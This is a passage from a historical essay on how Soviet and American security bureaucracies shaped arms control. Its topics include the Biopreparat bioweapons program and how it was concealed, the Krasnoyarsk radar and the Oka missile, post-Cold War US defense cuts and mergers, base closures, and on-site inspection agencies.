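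The arms industry could get a weapon approved almost unaided. Vitaly Katayev, who dealt with the industry on the staff of the party's Central Committee, said that a few party secretaries and the defense minister had approved the SS-20, a medium-range nuclear missile, without expert advice and under heavy pressure from designers and factories. Savranskaya and Blanton add in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that Dmitry Ustinov, defense minister from 1976, had made his career managing the arms industry. One general complained that the armed forces had "been taken over by the enemy".

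The Soviet Union had a separate committee for arms control. *The Big Five* (Savel'yev and Detinov, 1995), an account of the system by two participants, dates the committee to 1969. Its members came from the Central Committee, the Foreign Ministry, the Defense Ministry, the VPK and the KGB, and a group of specialists called the "Little Five" prepared its papers. Yuri Nazarkin led the Soviet delegation from 1989 in the talks on START, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear weapons. In *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021), he recalls that getting the five agencies to agree on his instructions was as hard as negotiating with the Americans. He still thinks the country needed the committee, because each member saw a different part of the problem. The American defense research organization CNA (2024) finds no comparable body in Russia today.

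After taking power in March 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev weakened the military's hold on this system. *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987), an American analysis from the National Security Archive, credits him with ending the military's monopoly on arms control expertise by listening more to civilians and setting up a rival group of experts inside the Central Committee.

The arms industry still did well at first. In 1983, President Ronald Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to defend the United States against missiles partly from space. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, describes how Soviet industry used SDI to win approval in July 1985 for two huge research programs, many of whose projects dated from the 1970s. A commission under the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov had already concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototype beam weapons before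 about 2000, but its report did not stop the programs.

Much of this work stopped because Gorbachev wanted an agreement enough to withhold support from weapons programs that got in the way. In February 1987 officials removed the weapons experiments from Skif-DM, a test spacecraft for a space laser, because the experiments might have damaged the talks. The spacecraft failed to reach orbit when it was launched in May, and by September work on the next one had ended, although nobody had formally canceled it.

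### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edges of a country, facing outward, since a radar in the interior might also guide interceptors. In the 1970s Soviet planners wanted a radar to cover the northeastern approaches. A permitted site near Norilsk, in the far north, had a harsh climate and no infrastructure for construction, so they chose one near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside the country. Savel'yev and Detinov, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), write that Ustinov and the General Staff settled the argument, mainly because of cost. Soviet officials then told the Americans the radar was for tracking objects in space.

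The Reagan administration made the Krasnoyarsk radar its chief example of Soviet cheating, and some hardliners took it as proof that Moscow was preparing to fight a nuclear war. In 1986 the CIA correctly reported that the radar filled a gap in early warning and that its builders had chosen the site to save money, but the report stayed secret until 2000.

Katayev kept thousands of pages of notes and official papers, now at Stanford University, that show what Soviet officials told each other. In a December 1986 note, translated by the National Security Archive, he wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a November 1987 memo in which the Big Five still recommended holding out for American concessions in return for action on the radar.

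In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He also said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this because Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memo. The military had created the problem, but civilian leaders kept up the cover story for at least two years after they knew it was false.

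### The Oka missile

In December 1987, Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet army had recently deployed the Oka, an advanced missile, and expected to keep it because it had been tested to only 400 kilometers. Secretary of State George Shultz warned that the United States would deploy similar missiles in Europe if the treaty left the Oka out. On April 13, 1987, Shevardnadze agreed in principle to include it, and Gorbachev confirmed this the next day.

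Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, would normally have taken part. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, Gorbachev and Shevardnadze deliberately invited him only to the part of the meeting after the concession. The next day's newspapers gave the impression that he had attended throughout and agreed. Akhromeyev did not oppose arms control; he had drafted Gorbachev's 1986 proposal to abolish nuclear weapons.

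Defense Minister Sergei Sokolov called the concession a "state crime". In May a young West German landed a small plane in central Moscow, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov with the more loyal Dmitry Yazov. Military officials resisted for about six months, under threat of party discipline, before giving in. The Soviet Union had to destroy 239 of the missiles.

The military had a good complaint about how Gorbachev made the decision, but a weaker one about the missile. On October 16 the Big Five discussed a paper that said a modified Oka could fly up to 600 kilometers and recommended keeping this from the Americans. The Americans were therefore closer to the truth than the army's public case suggested.

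Opponents of START also failed. In the spring of 1990 Oleg Baklanov, the Central Committee secretary for defense, told Gorbachev that the treaty would damage Soviet security. He cited a *Washington Post* article about Soviet concessions as proof that the Americans were getting everything they wanted. Gorbachev overruled him, and Nazarkin kept negotiating. In August 1991, a few weeks after the treaty was signed, Baklanov joined the failed coup against Gorbachev.

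### How Biopreparat began

The Soviet military had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s this work was achieving little. Senior officers had more faith in nuclear weapons, and some wanted to close the program. Soviet biology was also backward. For decades the party had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and had banned the teaching of ordinary theories of inheritance.

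Zilinskas credits two men with rescuing the program. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and party member who wanted money for the new science of genetic engineering. A colleague who later defected had heard that Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, urging a secret effort on the scale of the Soviet atomic bomb project. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that ten new drugs would win no support, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but many of the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg interviewed for their history of the program agreed that Ovchinnikov was its most important advocate.

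General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor, had run biological weapons work since 1954 and faced losing it. Ovchinnikov gave him an argument to use with officers who thought the work useless, namely that genetic engineering might produce plague that antibiotics could not cure. Former scientists guessed that the generals wanted such weapons to use against the survivors of a nuclear war with the United States, or against China's much larger population.

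Both men had something to gain. Several scientists said Ovchinnikov had no interest in weapons for their own sake but wanted political influence and research money to hand out. The arrangement resembles the one between President Clinton and the American laboratories, except that Soviet scientists offered to build weapons to get their laboratories.

A top-secret 1971 edict founded Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of medicines and other biological products. It took orders from the General Staff's new 15th Directorate, which Smirnov headed until 1985. The VPK oversaw its work, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas think the program could not have survived without the VPK's support. A 1974 edict promoted biotechnology in farming, medicine and industry, which helped explain the new institutes. The current head of Ovchinnikov's old institute has said that the Central Committee and the Council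 of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, approved three more joint decrees, in 1973, 1981 and 1985.

| Site | Run by | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Kirov | Defense Ministry | The oldest surviving military institute |
| Zagorsk | Defense Ministry | Viruses |
| Sverdlovsk | Defense Ministry | Mass production until 1979 |
| Leningrad | Biopreparat | Preparing germs for use in weapons |
| Obolensk | Biopreparat | Bacteria |
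| Koltsovo | Biopreparat | Viruses |
| Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan | Biopreparat | A plant able to make tons of anthrax |

Counts of the sites vary with what the author includes. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover. Ken Alibek's *Biohazard* mentions more than 40 sites. Alibek was Biopreparat's deputy chief from 1988 to 1992 and then defected to the United States. He put its staff at about 30,000, in a program of some 60,000 people, and its funding in the late 1980s at over $1 billion. These are one insider's estimates, and the dollar figure is especially rough because the Soviet state set its own prices and exchange rate.

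### How it stayed hidden

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, a year or less after founding Biopreparat. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Keeping the program secret within the Soviet government mattered as much as keeping it secret from other countries. Because the work was about to become illegal, officials classified it even more highly than nuclear weapons and created a special clearance for it. Zilinskas reports that very few civilian officials had this clearance in the early years. Diplomats could therefore deny the program in good faith, and officials who might have questioned its legality were unlikely to hear of it. In the early 1990s, American researchers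 recorded long interviews with former Soviet military planners, and the two volumes that resulted do not contain the word "biological".

Scientists who knew about the weapons program had to attend KGB briefings, where officers told them that the United States was secretly making biological weapons too. But President Nixon had ended the American offensive program in 1969, and reporters had watched its stocks being destroyed. The Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons laboratory in 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officers probably believed that the work had moved to universities and companies, which was hard to disprove.

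Some of this suspicion may have been sincere. Leitenberg and Zilinskas think that a false belief in an American program led Soviet officials to produce more anthrax and "may have led to the massive expansion" of that work, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). In his testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Leitenberg said that the Pentagon had been careless in publishing technical details of its old biological weapons, but also that Soviet officials had been inventing stories of American germ attacks since 1949. The heads of the Soviet intelligence services probably had evidence that the American program was over, but Zilinskas suspects that they did not pass it down.

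### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, the military production site in Sverdlovsk. The wind carried them over part of the city and six villages beyond it. At least 66 people died, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat.

When reports of the outbreak reached the West, American analysts re-examined their satellite photographs and intercepted messages. The National Security Archive notes that they found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound, and of a visit to the city by Ustinov. This was suggestive, but anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and some respected Western scientists found the meat story plausible. Nobody could settle the question without a right to inspect. In 1992 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson reached the city, and later showed that most of the victims had been in a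 narrow zone downwind of the compound.

The accident might have been a reason to end the program, but Soviet officials closed the plant and moved production to Stepnogorsk.

### After Pasechnik defected

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of Biopreparat's Leningrad institute, defected to Britain and began to describe the whole system. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses Katayev's papers to follow what officials in Moscow did next.

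In December they decided to keep to the story that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had natural causes. On January 5, 1990, the Foreign Ministry sent 15 people a draft resolution that would have told Western governments the accident was under investigation and offered to exchange some information. Yazov objected in writing five days later, saying that there had been no accident at the compound and that an exchange would contradict the Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry withdrew the wording the next day. Two Central Committee staff members complained that the deputy foreign minister responsible had "no right to disclose" such information. One of them was Katayev, who had been frank about the radar in an internal note but opposed sharing this information with outsiders.

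The American and British ambassadors protested jointly on May 14. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a letter he had requested about the program. Hoffman calls the letter a very selective account and concludes that Soviet officials lied to each other and to their president.

Two days later, Secretary of State James Baker raised the matter with Shevardnadze as they drove to a monastery at Zagorsk, the town with the military's virus institute. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be true but would check. President George H. W. Bush discussed it privately with Gorbachev on June 2. In late July officials met in Zaikov's office to write Shevardnadze's reply, which he gave Baker on August 1: "We have no biological weapons." Shevardnadze later hinted in his memoirs that he had been dishonest with Baker.

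In a reply held in the Meselson Archive, apparently from the same months, the Soviets also invited American specialists to visit that year and proposed joint research on defense against biological weapons. American and British experts toured Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before.

### What Gorbachev knew

Alibek's account is the most damaging to Gorbachev. Alibek wrote that Gorbachev signed a five-year plan in 1986 that greatly expanded the program. If so, Gorbachev was funding new biological weapons while offering to abolish nuclear ones.

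Zilinskas says that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to follow decisions at the top, so much of what Alibek wrote about the Kremlin may be secondhand. The program's records remain secret, so historians cannot check the signature. Other specialists have doubted Alibek's claims about hybrids of smallpox and other viruses. He later worked in the United States for companies that received government money for defense against biological weapons, which gave him a stake in the threat. None of this discredits his description of the places where he worked, and much of that description matches what Pasechnik and other former scientists reported.

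The joint decree of 1985 lends Alibek some support. If the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved it after March, they did so under Gorbachev. But a general secretary signed many documents, and he would not have learned much about the weapons from a decree on "biosecurity". Hoffman considers Gorbachev's role unclear until Zaikov's letter of May 15, 1990.

Ignorance is no longer a good defense for Gorbachev after that date, because he had heard about the program from a Politburo colleague and then from the president of the United States. The eight documents that Hoffman published include no order from him to deceive Baker, but it is hard to believe that his foreign minister told such a lie without his consent. He had political reasons to allow it, since START was unfinished, Baklanov was attacking it as a betrayal, and a confession would have given the treaty's American critics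 fresh evidence that Moscow cheated. Gorbachev had defeated the generals over the Oka in 1987 because he wanted the INF Treaty, but exposing Biopreparat in 1990 might have wrecked START, the treaty he wanted most.

### Yeltsin's order and the closed institutes

Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention, and he ordered the offensive work to stop. He already knew part of the story because he had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. His diplomats declared to the United Nations that all offensive work had ended on the day of his decree.

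Western governments did not believe it. The Spectator (1993) obtained a private letter of August 1992 in which the British and American foreign ministers told their Russian counterpart that they were "very concerned" about aspects of the program. The magazine doubted that the Russian government fully controlled Biopreparat. Yeltsin had also put a general from the chemical weapons program in charge of the committee that was supposed to carry out the ban.

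In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain promised in a joint statement to allow visits to each other's sites. American and British experts visited several Russian civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited American and British ones, including pharmaceutical plants. The process then broke down over the military institutes. Russia wanted equal access to Western military sites, and neither side accepted the other's terms. Zilinskas blames the Russian Defense Ministry, which kept its institutes running and their work secret despite Yeltsin's order.

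A US government audit in 2000, summarized by the Acronym Institute, also found that Russia generally let Americans into the civilian institutes whose scientists received American grants but "consistently rebuffed" requests to inspect the military ones.

After Vladimir Putin became acting president at the end of 1999, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission and again said that all the Soviet work had been defensive. In a 2012 newspaper essay, Putin included "genetic" technology in a list of future weapons. His defense minister then promised a plan to carry out the tasks set in the essay. Zilinskas finds it hard to see how anyone could build a genetic weapon without breaking the convention, but Putin's mention of the technology doesn't prove that Russia has tried to build one.

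Russia still keeps the institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk (now Sergiyev Posad) and Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) closed to foreign inspectors. Satellite photographs published in 2024 showed large new buildings at Sergiyev Posad. The US State Department has said since 2021 that Russia has an offensive program, and repeated the finding in 2025, but Russia denies having one. Defensive research needs many of the same laboratories, so photographs of buildings cannot settle the dispute. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* describes considerable uncertainty over whether Russia ever dismantled the Soviet program it inherited.

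### Defiance or policy

For most of the program's history, Biopreparat was carrying out state policy when it made anthrax. The country's highest bodies approved the program in a series of decrees over 14 years and paid for it, and the VPK supervised it. The organizations with a stake in the program exerted influence more by shaping what the country's leaders believed than by defying them. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov persuaded the leaders to back the program, the intelligence services reported an American threat to justify it, and Zaikov gave Gorbachev a misleading history of it when Gorbachev finally asked.

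"Defiance" better describes what happened after Yeltsin's order in 1992, though he may not have tried very hard to enforce it, because he needed the army's support and the economy was collapsing. Putin ended any conflict between the president and the institutes by adopting the military's version of events.

Soviet generals do not seem to have fought the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, although it banned a whole branch of their work. They later fought bitterly over the INF Treaty's ban on a single type of missile, the Oka. Inspectors would confirm that the missiles were destroyed, but the 1972 agreement had no inspectors, so the military could let its leaders sign the convention and lose nothing. Soviet records from 1972 are still closed, and some officers may not have cared about biological weapons, but an agency's failure to object to an agreement is poor evidence that it intends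 to comply.

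## Arms industries and intelligence agencies after the Cold War

The Soviet biological weapons institutes survived partly because so few people knew about them, whereas American arms makers and intelligence agencies faced much more scrutiny. When the Soviet bloc collapsed between 1989 and 1991, the American organizations lost the rival that justified most of their budgets, and legislators had other uses for the money. The strongest version of the theory about organizational stakes holds that such organizations can always preserve the belief in a threat, or at least the spending it justifies. If that were true, American military spending would hardly have fallen in the 1990s.

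### How much they lost

Annual U.S. budget authority for defense fell by 33 percent after inflation between fiscal years 1985 and 2000, and the part for buying weapons fell by 60 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Budget for FY2001*. Thomson (1998), in *Defense-related employment and spending, 1996–2006*, counted everyone whose job depended on military spending, from soldiers to the staff of companies that sold parts to arms makers. Intelligence budgets were secret, but a commission that reviewed the agencies for Congress and the president gave percentages in *The Cost of Intelligence* (1996).

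| What fell | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Defense budget authority, after inflation | 1985–2000 | down 33% |
| Weapons procurement, after inflation | 1985–2000 | down 60% |
| All defense-related jobs | 1987–1996 | 6.94 million to 4.49 million |
| Private defense-related jobs | 1987–1996 | 3.54 million to 2.12 million |
| Intelligence spending, after inflation | 1989–1996 | down about 21% |
| Intelligence staff | 1991–2001, partly planned | down about 24% |

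The end of the Cold War does not explain all of the decline in defense spending. Budget authority peaked in 1985, four years before the Berlin Wall fell, when Congress was worried about the deficit. The cuts also followed a very large buildup. In 2000 the government still spent almost as much on defense, after inflation, as in an average peacetime year of the Cold War, and private companies had about 470,000 more defense-related jobs in 1996 than in 1977. Arms makers could not keep budgets at their Reagan-era peak. It is harder to say whether they helped keep spending near its earlier level, since the United States still had allies to defend and had fought a war with Iraq in 1991.

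Intelligence agencies did better than the armed services. Their funding had grown by 125 percent in the 1980s, and in 1996 it was still 80 percent above its 1980 level, while the rest of the defense budget was 4 percent below. The commission found that most defense secretaries had started from the previous year's figure and treated intelligence a little more generously than everything else. It could not find a standard for how much intelligence is enough. It also noted that agencies can usually move their collectors to a new target when an old one stops being a threat, which a tank factory cannot do.

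### The Last Supper

In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin invited the heads of the largest arms companies to dinner at the Pentagon. Norman Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, recalls in WBUR's *The last supper* (2023) that he asked Aspin why they were there, and Aspin told him he would find out in about 15 minutes and probably wouldn't like it. William Perry, Aspin's deputy, then showed a chart with more companies than the shrinking budget could support. Perry encouraged the companies to merge and said the Pentagon would help with the costs. Augustine later named the dinner the Last Supper.

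Mergers reduced the number of prime contractors, the companies that deal directly with the government, from 51 to five, according to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022). The remaining five were Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Raytheon, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman. The number of companies making tactical missiles fell from 13 in 1990 to three in 1998.

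But the dinner probably didn't cause the mergers. *Merger Mania* (Korb 1996) puts the value of military mergers at $300 million in 1991 and $14.2 billion in 1993. Some of the large 1993 deals were under way before Perry spoke. Martin Marietta, for example, had announced its purchase of General Electric's aerospace business in November 1992. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins 2025) reports that a Pentagon official had already told executives in 1992 that mergers were inevitable. Mullins also cites research by Nayantara Hensel, who found that defense mergers tracked mergers in the wider economy more closely than they tracked Pentagon spending. Mullins grants that the new policy may have sped up the mergers and helped some deals get antitrust approval.

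In July 1993, the Pentagon announced that it would reimburse merging companies for some of the cost of closing plants and laying off workers, provided that the merger was expected to save the government money or preserve a critical capability. Critics called this "payoffs for layoffs". According to GAO's *Restructuring Costs Paid, Savings Realized, and Means to Ensure Benefits* (1998), an audit for Congress, the Pentagon had paid $314.7 million for seven mergers and estimated that it had saved $2.46 billion. GAO agreed that the companies' costs had fallen but could not trace the savings to the price of any weapon. Some of the savings would have come without the mergers. Lockheed Martin credited its merger with 1,153 job cuts at one division in 1995, but Lockheed had forecast 849 cuts there before the merger.

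Companies accepted these side payments for shrinking. Their shareholders could profit from a smaller industry. General Dynamics, for example, sold its missile, aircraft and space businesses to rivals in the early 1990s and returned much of the money to its owners. Workers and factory towns had no similar way to benefit, and they also had representatives in Congress.

### Fewer companies, the same factories

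Gholz and Sapolsky (1999) found in *Restructuring the U.S. Defense Industry* that ten years of cuts had not closed any production line for a major Cold War weapon. The factories were still building the same aircraft, ships and armored vehicles, or slightly newer versions of them.

*Eliminating Excess Defense Production* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997) describes mergers that left production lines open. Lockheed Martin still ran all three of its original aircraft lines, in California, Texas and Georgia. Northrop, Grumman and Vought had made aircraft structures in nine plants before they combined, and all nine were open afterward. The Navy decided in 1995 to build all its submarines in Connecticut, but the Newport News shipyard in Virginia lobbied hard, and the next year Congress gave the shipyard a submarine to build against the Navy's wishes. The United States owned about 16,000 main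 battle tanks, while by the paper's count the Army's heavy divisions and the Marines needed 2,100.

They argue that contractors' influence over what the government bought grew as the threat shrank, which is nearly the opposite of the theory that companies need a threat. During the Cold War, in their account, members of Congress were frightened enough to listen when officers said that a weapon was useless, so the government often canceled weapons. Once the danger had passed, Congress gave less weight to military advice and more to jobs, so contractors with a factory in the right district had no need to invent a new enemy.

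The finding depends on a narrow definition, since Gholz and Sapolsky count only plants that assemble whole ships, aircraft or vehicles, and leave out those that make ammunition or large components such as wings and radars. A line can also stay open while building very little. Aerospace jobs that depended on defense fell from 492,000 to 228,000 between 1987 and 1996, so lobbying evidently protected factories more than jobs. Still, a company needs an open line to start again. To close the lines, Gholz and Sapolsky proposed that the government buy out the unneeded companies, pay off their workers and compensate the surrounding towns.

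### Exports and conversion

Foreign orders kept some production lines open. In September 1992, two months before an election, President George H. W. Bush announced the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan at the General Dynamics plant in Fort Worth, Texas. Ten years earlier the United States had told China that it would gradually reduce arms sales to Taiwan. Bush could justify the sale by citing China's purchases of advanced fighters from Russia, but the place and date of the announcement suggest that Texan jobs mattered too. The sale is one of the decade's clearest cases of an arms maker's interest weakening an existing understanding between rivals. In 1995 President Clinton made the health of the arms industry one of the official criteria for approving exports, and Congress authorized up to $15 billion in loan guarantees for foreign buyers.

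Companies could also try to convert by using their military plants and skills to make civilian products. Many small suppliers managed it because they had always sold to both markets. The prime contractors mostly failed, and Augustine described the industry's record at conversion as "unblemished by success". A shipyard used to building warships for a billion dollars or more had trouble making money on a $40 million tanker.

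Clinton began a five-year program of reinvestment and conversion in 1993. Its best-known part was the Technology Reinvestment Project, which paid up to half the cost of developing technology with both military and civilian uses. Companies and universities submitted nearly 3,000 proposals for the first round. Some supporters saw the project as help for companies leaving defense, while the Pentagon agency that ran it wanted cheaper electronics for weapons. The Republicans who took over Congress in 1995 thought it wasted military money on civilian industry and ended it. *Arming the Future*, a book from the Council on Foreign Relations edited by Ann Markusen and Sean Costigan, gives such programs mixed reviews and warns that the greater political power of merged defense companies could distort military policy.

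### How Congress closed its own bases

Military bases had at least as many local defenders as factories did, but Congress closed about a hundred major bases. It had closed almost none in the decade before 1988, because any member could add conditions or delays to protect a base at home, and colleagues helped, expecting help in return.

In 1990 Congress passed a law limiting its own power to block military base closures. The defense secretary proposed a list of closures, and an independent commission held hearings and revised it. The president could accept or reject the list only as a whole. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless both houses voted within 45 days to reject the entire list.

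Suppose the closure list has 30 bases in 30 districts. If the House votes on each base separately, the 30 members can trade favors with others until every base is safe. If it votes once on the whole list, they have nothing to trade, and to save the 30 bases the other 405 members would have to give up the savings and risk a new list that includes their own bases. The 30 can still vote against the list and tell their voters that they fought. In 1995 the House voted 343 to 75 against rejecting that year's list.

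By early 1995, earlier rounds had marked 15 percent of bases for closure, according to GAO's *Defense Sector*. The commission method overcame resistance without paying opponents to give in, though towns got federal aid and often the land. It works only when Congress agrees to use it. In 1995 Clinton tried to save jobs at two large Air Force depots on the closure list, in California and Texas, by having private companies do the work on the same sites. Members who had accepted closures at home felt cheated. Congress allowed only one more round, in 2005, and never set up a similar commission for weapons factories.

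### Russia's arms industry

The Russian arms industry had been far more powerful than the American one and lost far more. The Soviet defense ministries disappeared with the Soviet state. In 1992 President Yeltsin's nearly bankrupt government cut weapons purchases by about two-thirds. It often failed to pay factories even for what it had ordered.

Sapolsky and Gholz thought that Russian plants had an advantage in converting to civilian production, since Soviet consumers had lacked so much. Some plants did start making milking machines and diapers. But market reforms also let in better foreign goods, inflation wiped out people's savings, and the factories had little money to retool. Their civilian output fell steeply along with their military output. American help with dismantling Soviet weapons reached only some of the factories.

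Russian factory managers turned to politics. In 1992 the Civic Union, an alliance in which they had a large part, pressed Yeltsin to slow his reforms. It helped bring industrialists into the government, and the central bank kept many plants open with cheap credit. But the Civic Union won only about 2 percent of the vote in the December 1993 election. The managers wanted subsidies and orders more than a return to confrontation with the West, but the state couldn't afford them.

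Exports became the main hope of Russia's arms industry, with China and India as the largest customers. This gave the industry a new stake in foreign policy. In 1995 Russia privately promised the United States not to sign new arms contracts with Iran, but it withdrew the promise in 2000. Russian exporters wanted the Iranian market back, but President Putin also had diplomatic reasons to withdraw the promise, so the exporters' influence on the decision is uncertain. The Russian state resumed large orders only after oil revenue had refilled the treasury and Putin had decided to rearm.

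### Arms makers and the enlargement of NATO

People in the United States suspected the arms industry of looking for a new mission in Eastern Europe. NATO was considering former Soviet allies as members. New members would need equipment compatible with that of existing members, and the *New York Times* reported in June 1997 that the market for fighter aircraft alone might be worth $10 billion.

The arms industry's lobbying for NATO enlargement is well documented. Bruce Jackson, a Lockheed Martin executive in charge of strategic planning, helped found the US Committee to Expand NATO in 1996 and became its president, though he said he did this in his own time. Norman Augustine, then the head of Lockheed Martin, toured Central and Eastern Europe in 1997. The claim that such efforts caused enlargement is an inference, and the dates count against it. Clinton had already said in Prague in January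 1994 that the question was no longer whether NATO would take new members but when. James Goldgeier's history of the decision, *Not Whether But When* (1999), gives most of the credit to a few officials around the national security adviser, Anthony Lake. Polish and Czech leaders had also pressed Clinton in person.

The Pentagon was one of the main opponents of rapid NATO enlargement. Perry, who had become defense secretary in 1994, thought it would ruin relations with Russia and later wrote that he had considered resigning over it. His opposition is evidence against the view that security agencies simply wanted a hostile Russia. The arms industry's best chance to influence the outcome came in the Senate, which approved membership for Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in April 1998 by 80 votes to 19. Given that margin, lobbyists probably did not decide the result. Fighter sales were also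 disappointing at first. Poland bought 48 F-16s in 2003 with an American government loan, but Hungary and the Czech Republic leased Swedish fighters.

The countries that wanted to join NATO had good reasons to fear Russia, which later invaded Georgia and Ukraine, neither of them a member. Opponents of enlargement cite the same wars to support their case. The diplomat George Kennan had predicted in 1997 that enlargement would inflame Russian nationalism, and there is no way to test what would have happened without it. Lockheed Martin's hopes of selling aircraft don't show which side was right.

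### New targets for the intelligence agencies

The intelligence agencies had to defend their existence as well as their budgets. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had defended Team B in the 1970s, introduced bills to abolish the CIA. The agencies began to talk about other dangers. When satellites started to photograph sea ice for environmental scientists, people wondered whether the agencies were inventing work, although the photography was largely Senator Al Gore's idea.

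Among the intelligence agencies' activities after the Cold War, economic intelligence looks most like a search for a mission. In late 1991 the White House asked about 20 departments and agencies what they would need to know over the next 15 years, and Robert Gates, the CIA director, said that about 40 percent of the new requests concerned economics. The demand was real, but the departments did not have to pay for the intelligence, and officials admitted to the intelligence commission that they would ask for less if they did. Foreign economic espionage was a real danger, since a former head of French intelligence acknowledged that his service had spied on American companies. The CIA's directors also refused to steal secrets for American companies, which was the most ambitious version of the mission.

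The case for watching the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons was much stronger. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq found a nuclear weapons program far larger than American intelligence agencies had suspected, and in 1992 the agencies found signs of another in North Korea.

Terrorism was an old mission for the CIA, which had set up a center for it in 1986, when the Soviet Union was still the main enemy. The agency also gained few people from its supposed search for new work. Federal News Network's *Intel agencies determined to avoid another workforce 'bathtub' effect* reports that only 25 new officers joined the CIA's clandestine service in 1995. In the CIA's *Written Statement for the Record of the Director of Central Intelligence* (2004), George Tenet, the director, told the September 11 commission that the intelligence agencies had lost close to a quarter of their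 people in the 1990s. Tenet had reason to blame budget cuts, because the attacks had happened while he was in charge, but his figure matches the one that the intelligence commission had published in 1996, five years before the attacks.

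## Inspection and threat reduction as new work for security agencies

For much of the 1990s, arms makers looked for new customers and intelligence agencies looked for new targets, but a few organizations found work in arms control. Their staff counted missiles abolished by treaty, paid shipyards and factories to cut them up, or sold the uranium from old warheads. Under the consent condition, such work should make an agency more willing to accept limits if it brings enough money and autonomy. It might also give the agency a reason to defend the agreement after the leaders who signed it are gone.

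### Inspectors from the missile units

For more than 30 years, the United States had asked the Soviet Union to allow on-site inspections, but it had carried out hardly any. American officers made only one in 1987, under a European agreement that let states watch each other's military exercises, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency*. The INF Treaty, signed that December, allowed the two countries more than 340 inspections in its first full year.

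In January 1988 President Reagan ordered the Pentagon to set up the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA). *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (Willford 1997) reports that some of its first 40 members had served in the Army battalions and Air Force wings whose missiles the treaty abolished. So a little of the new work went to people whose old work was ending, but far too little to compensate their units.

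Planners expected the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA) to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It had 241 people at the end of 1990, 517 a year later and over 840 at the end of 1996. Much of the growth in 1991 came from a treaty, with six official languages, that limited tanks, artillery and aircraft across Europe. OSIA also supported United Nations inspectors in Iraq, and in 1992 its Russian speakers helped distribute food in former Soviet cities.

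According to Willford, the On-Site Inspection Agency took on its main new duties on orders from the president, the National Security Council or the Pentagon, and the treaties did require a lot of inspecting. The agency's growth still resembles Niskanen's model, in which bureaus try to maximize their budgets. It may have wanted the work more than Willford's account suggests, since an official history is unlikely to mention lobbying.

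OSIA had little autonomy. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs and two under secretaries of defense supervised it, and the State Department, the arms control agency and the FBI each chose one of its deputy directors. The FBI's choice handled counterintelligence. This arrangement gave each department that might have objected to inspections some control over them. The Soviet Union did something similar. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* notes that a general from the strategic rocket forces ran the Soviet inspection center, under the Defense Ministry.

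By May 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles under the INF Treaty and the Soviet Union 1,846, with the other side's inspectors watching. This inspection work does not explain why the Pentagon accepted the treaty, because Reagan created the On-Site Inspection Agency five weeks after he signed it.

In October 1998 the Pentagon merged OSIA and an agency that supported American nuclear forces into the new Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). DTRA's *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2025) describes inspectors who check that Russian plutonium reactors remain shut and who escort foreign inspectors at American chemical weapons sites. DTRA also runs 32 monitoring stations and a laboratory for the test ban treaty that the Senate rejected. But other parts of the agency help commanders plan attacks. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, has called DTRA "the world's leading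 expert on deeply buried underground targets". An agency with both jobs can move people from one to the other when a treaty begins or ends. This makes it easier to reassure but gives it less reason to fight for any particular treaty.

### Measuring each other's explosions

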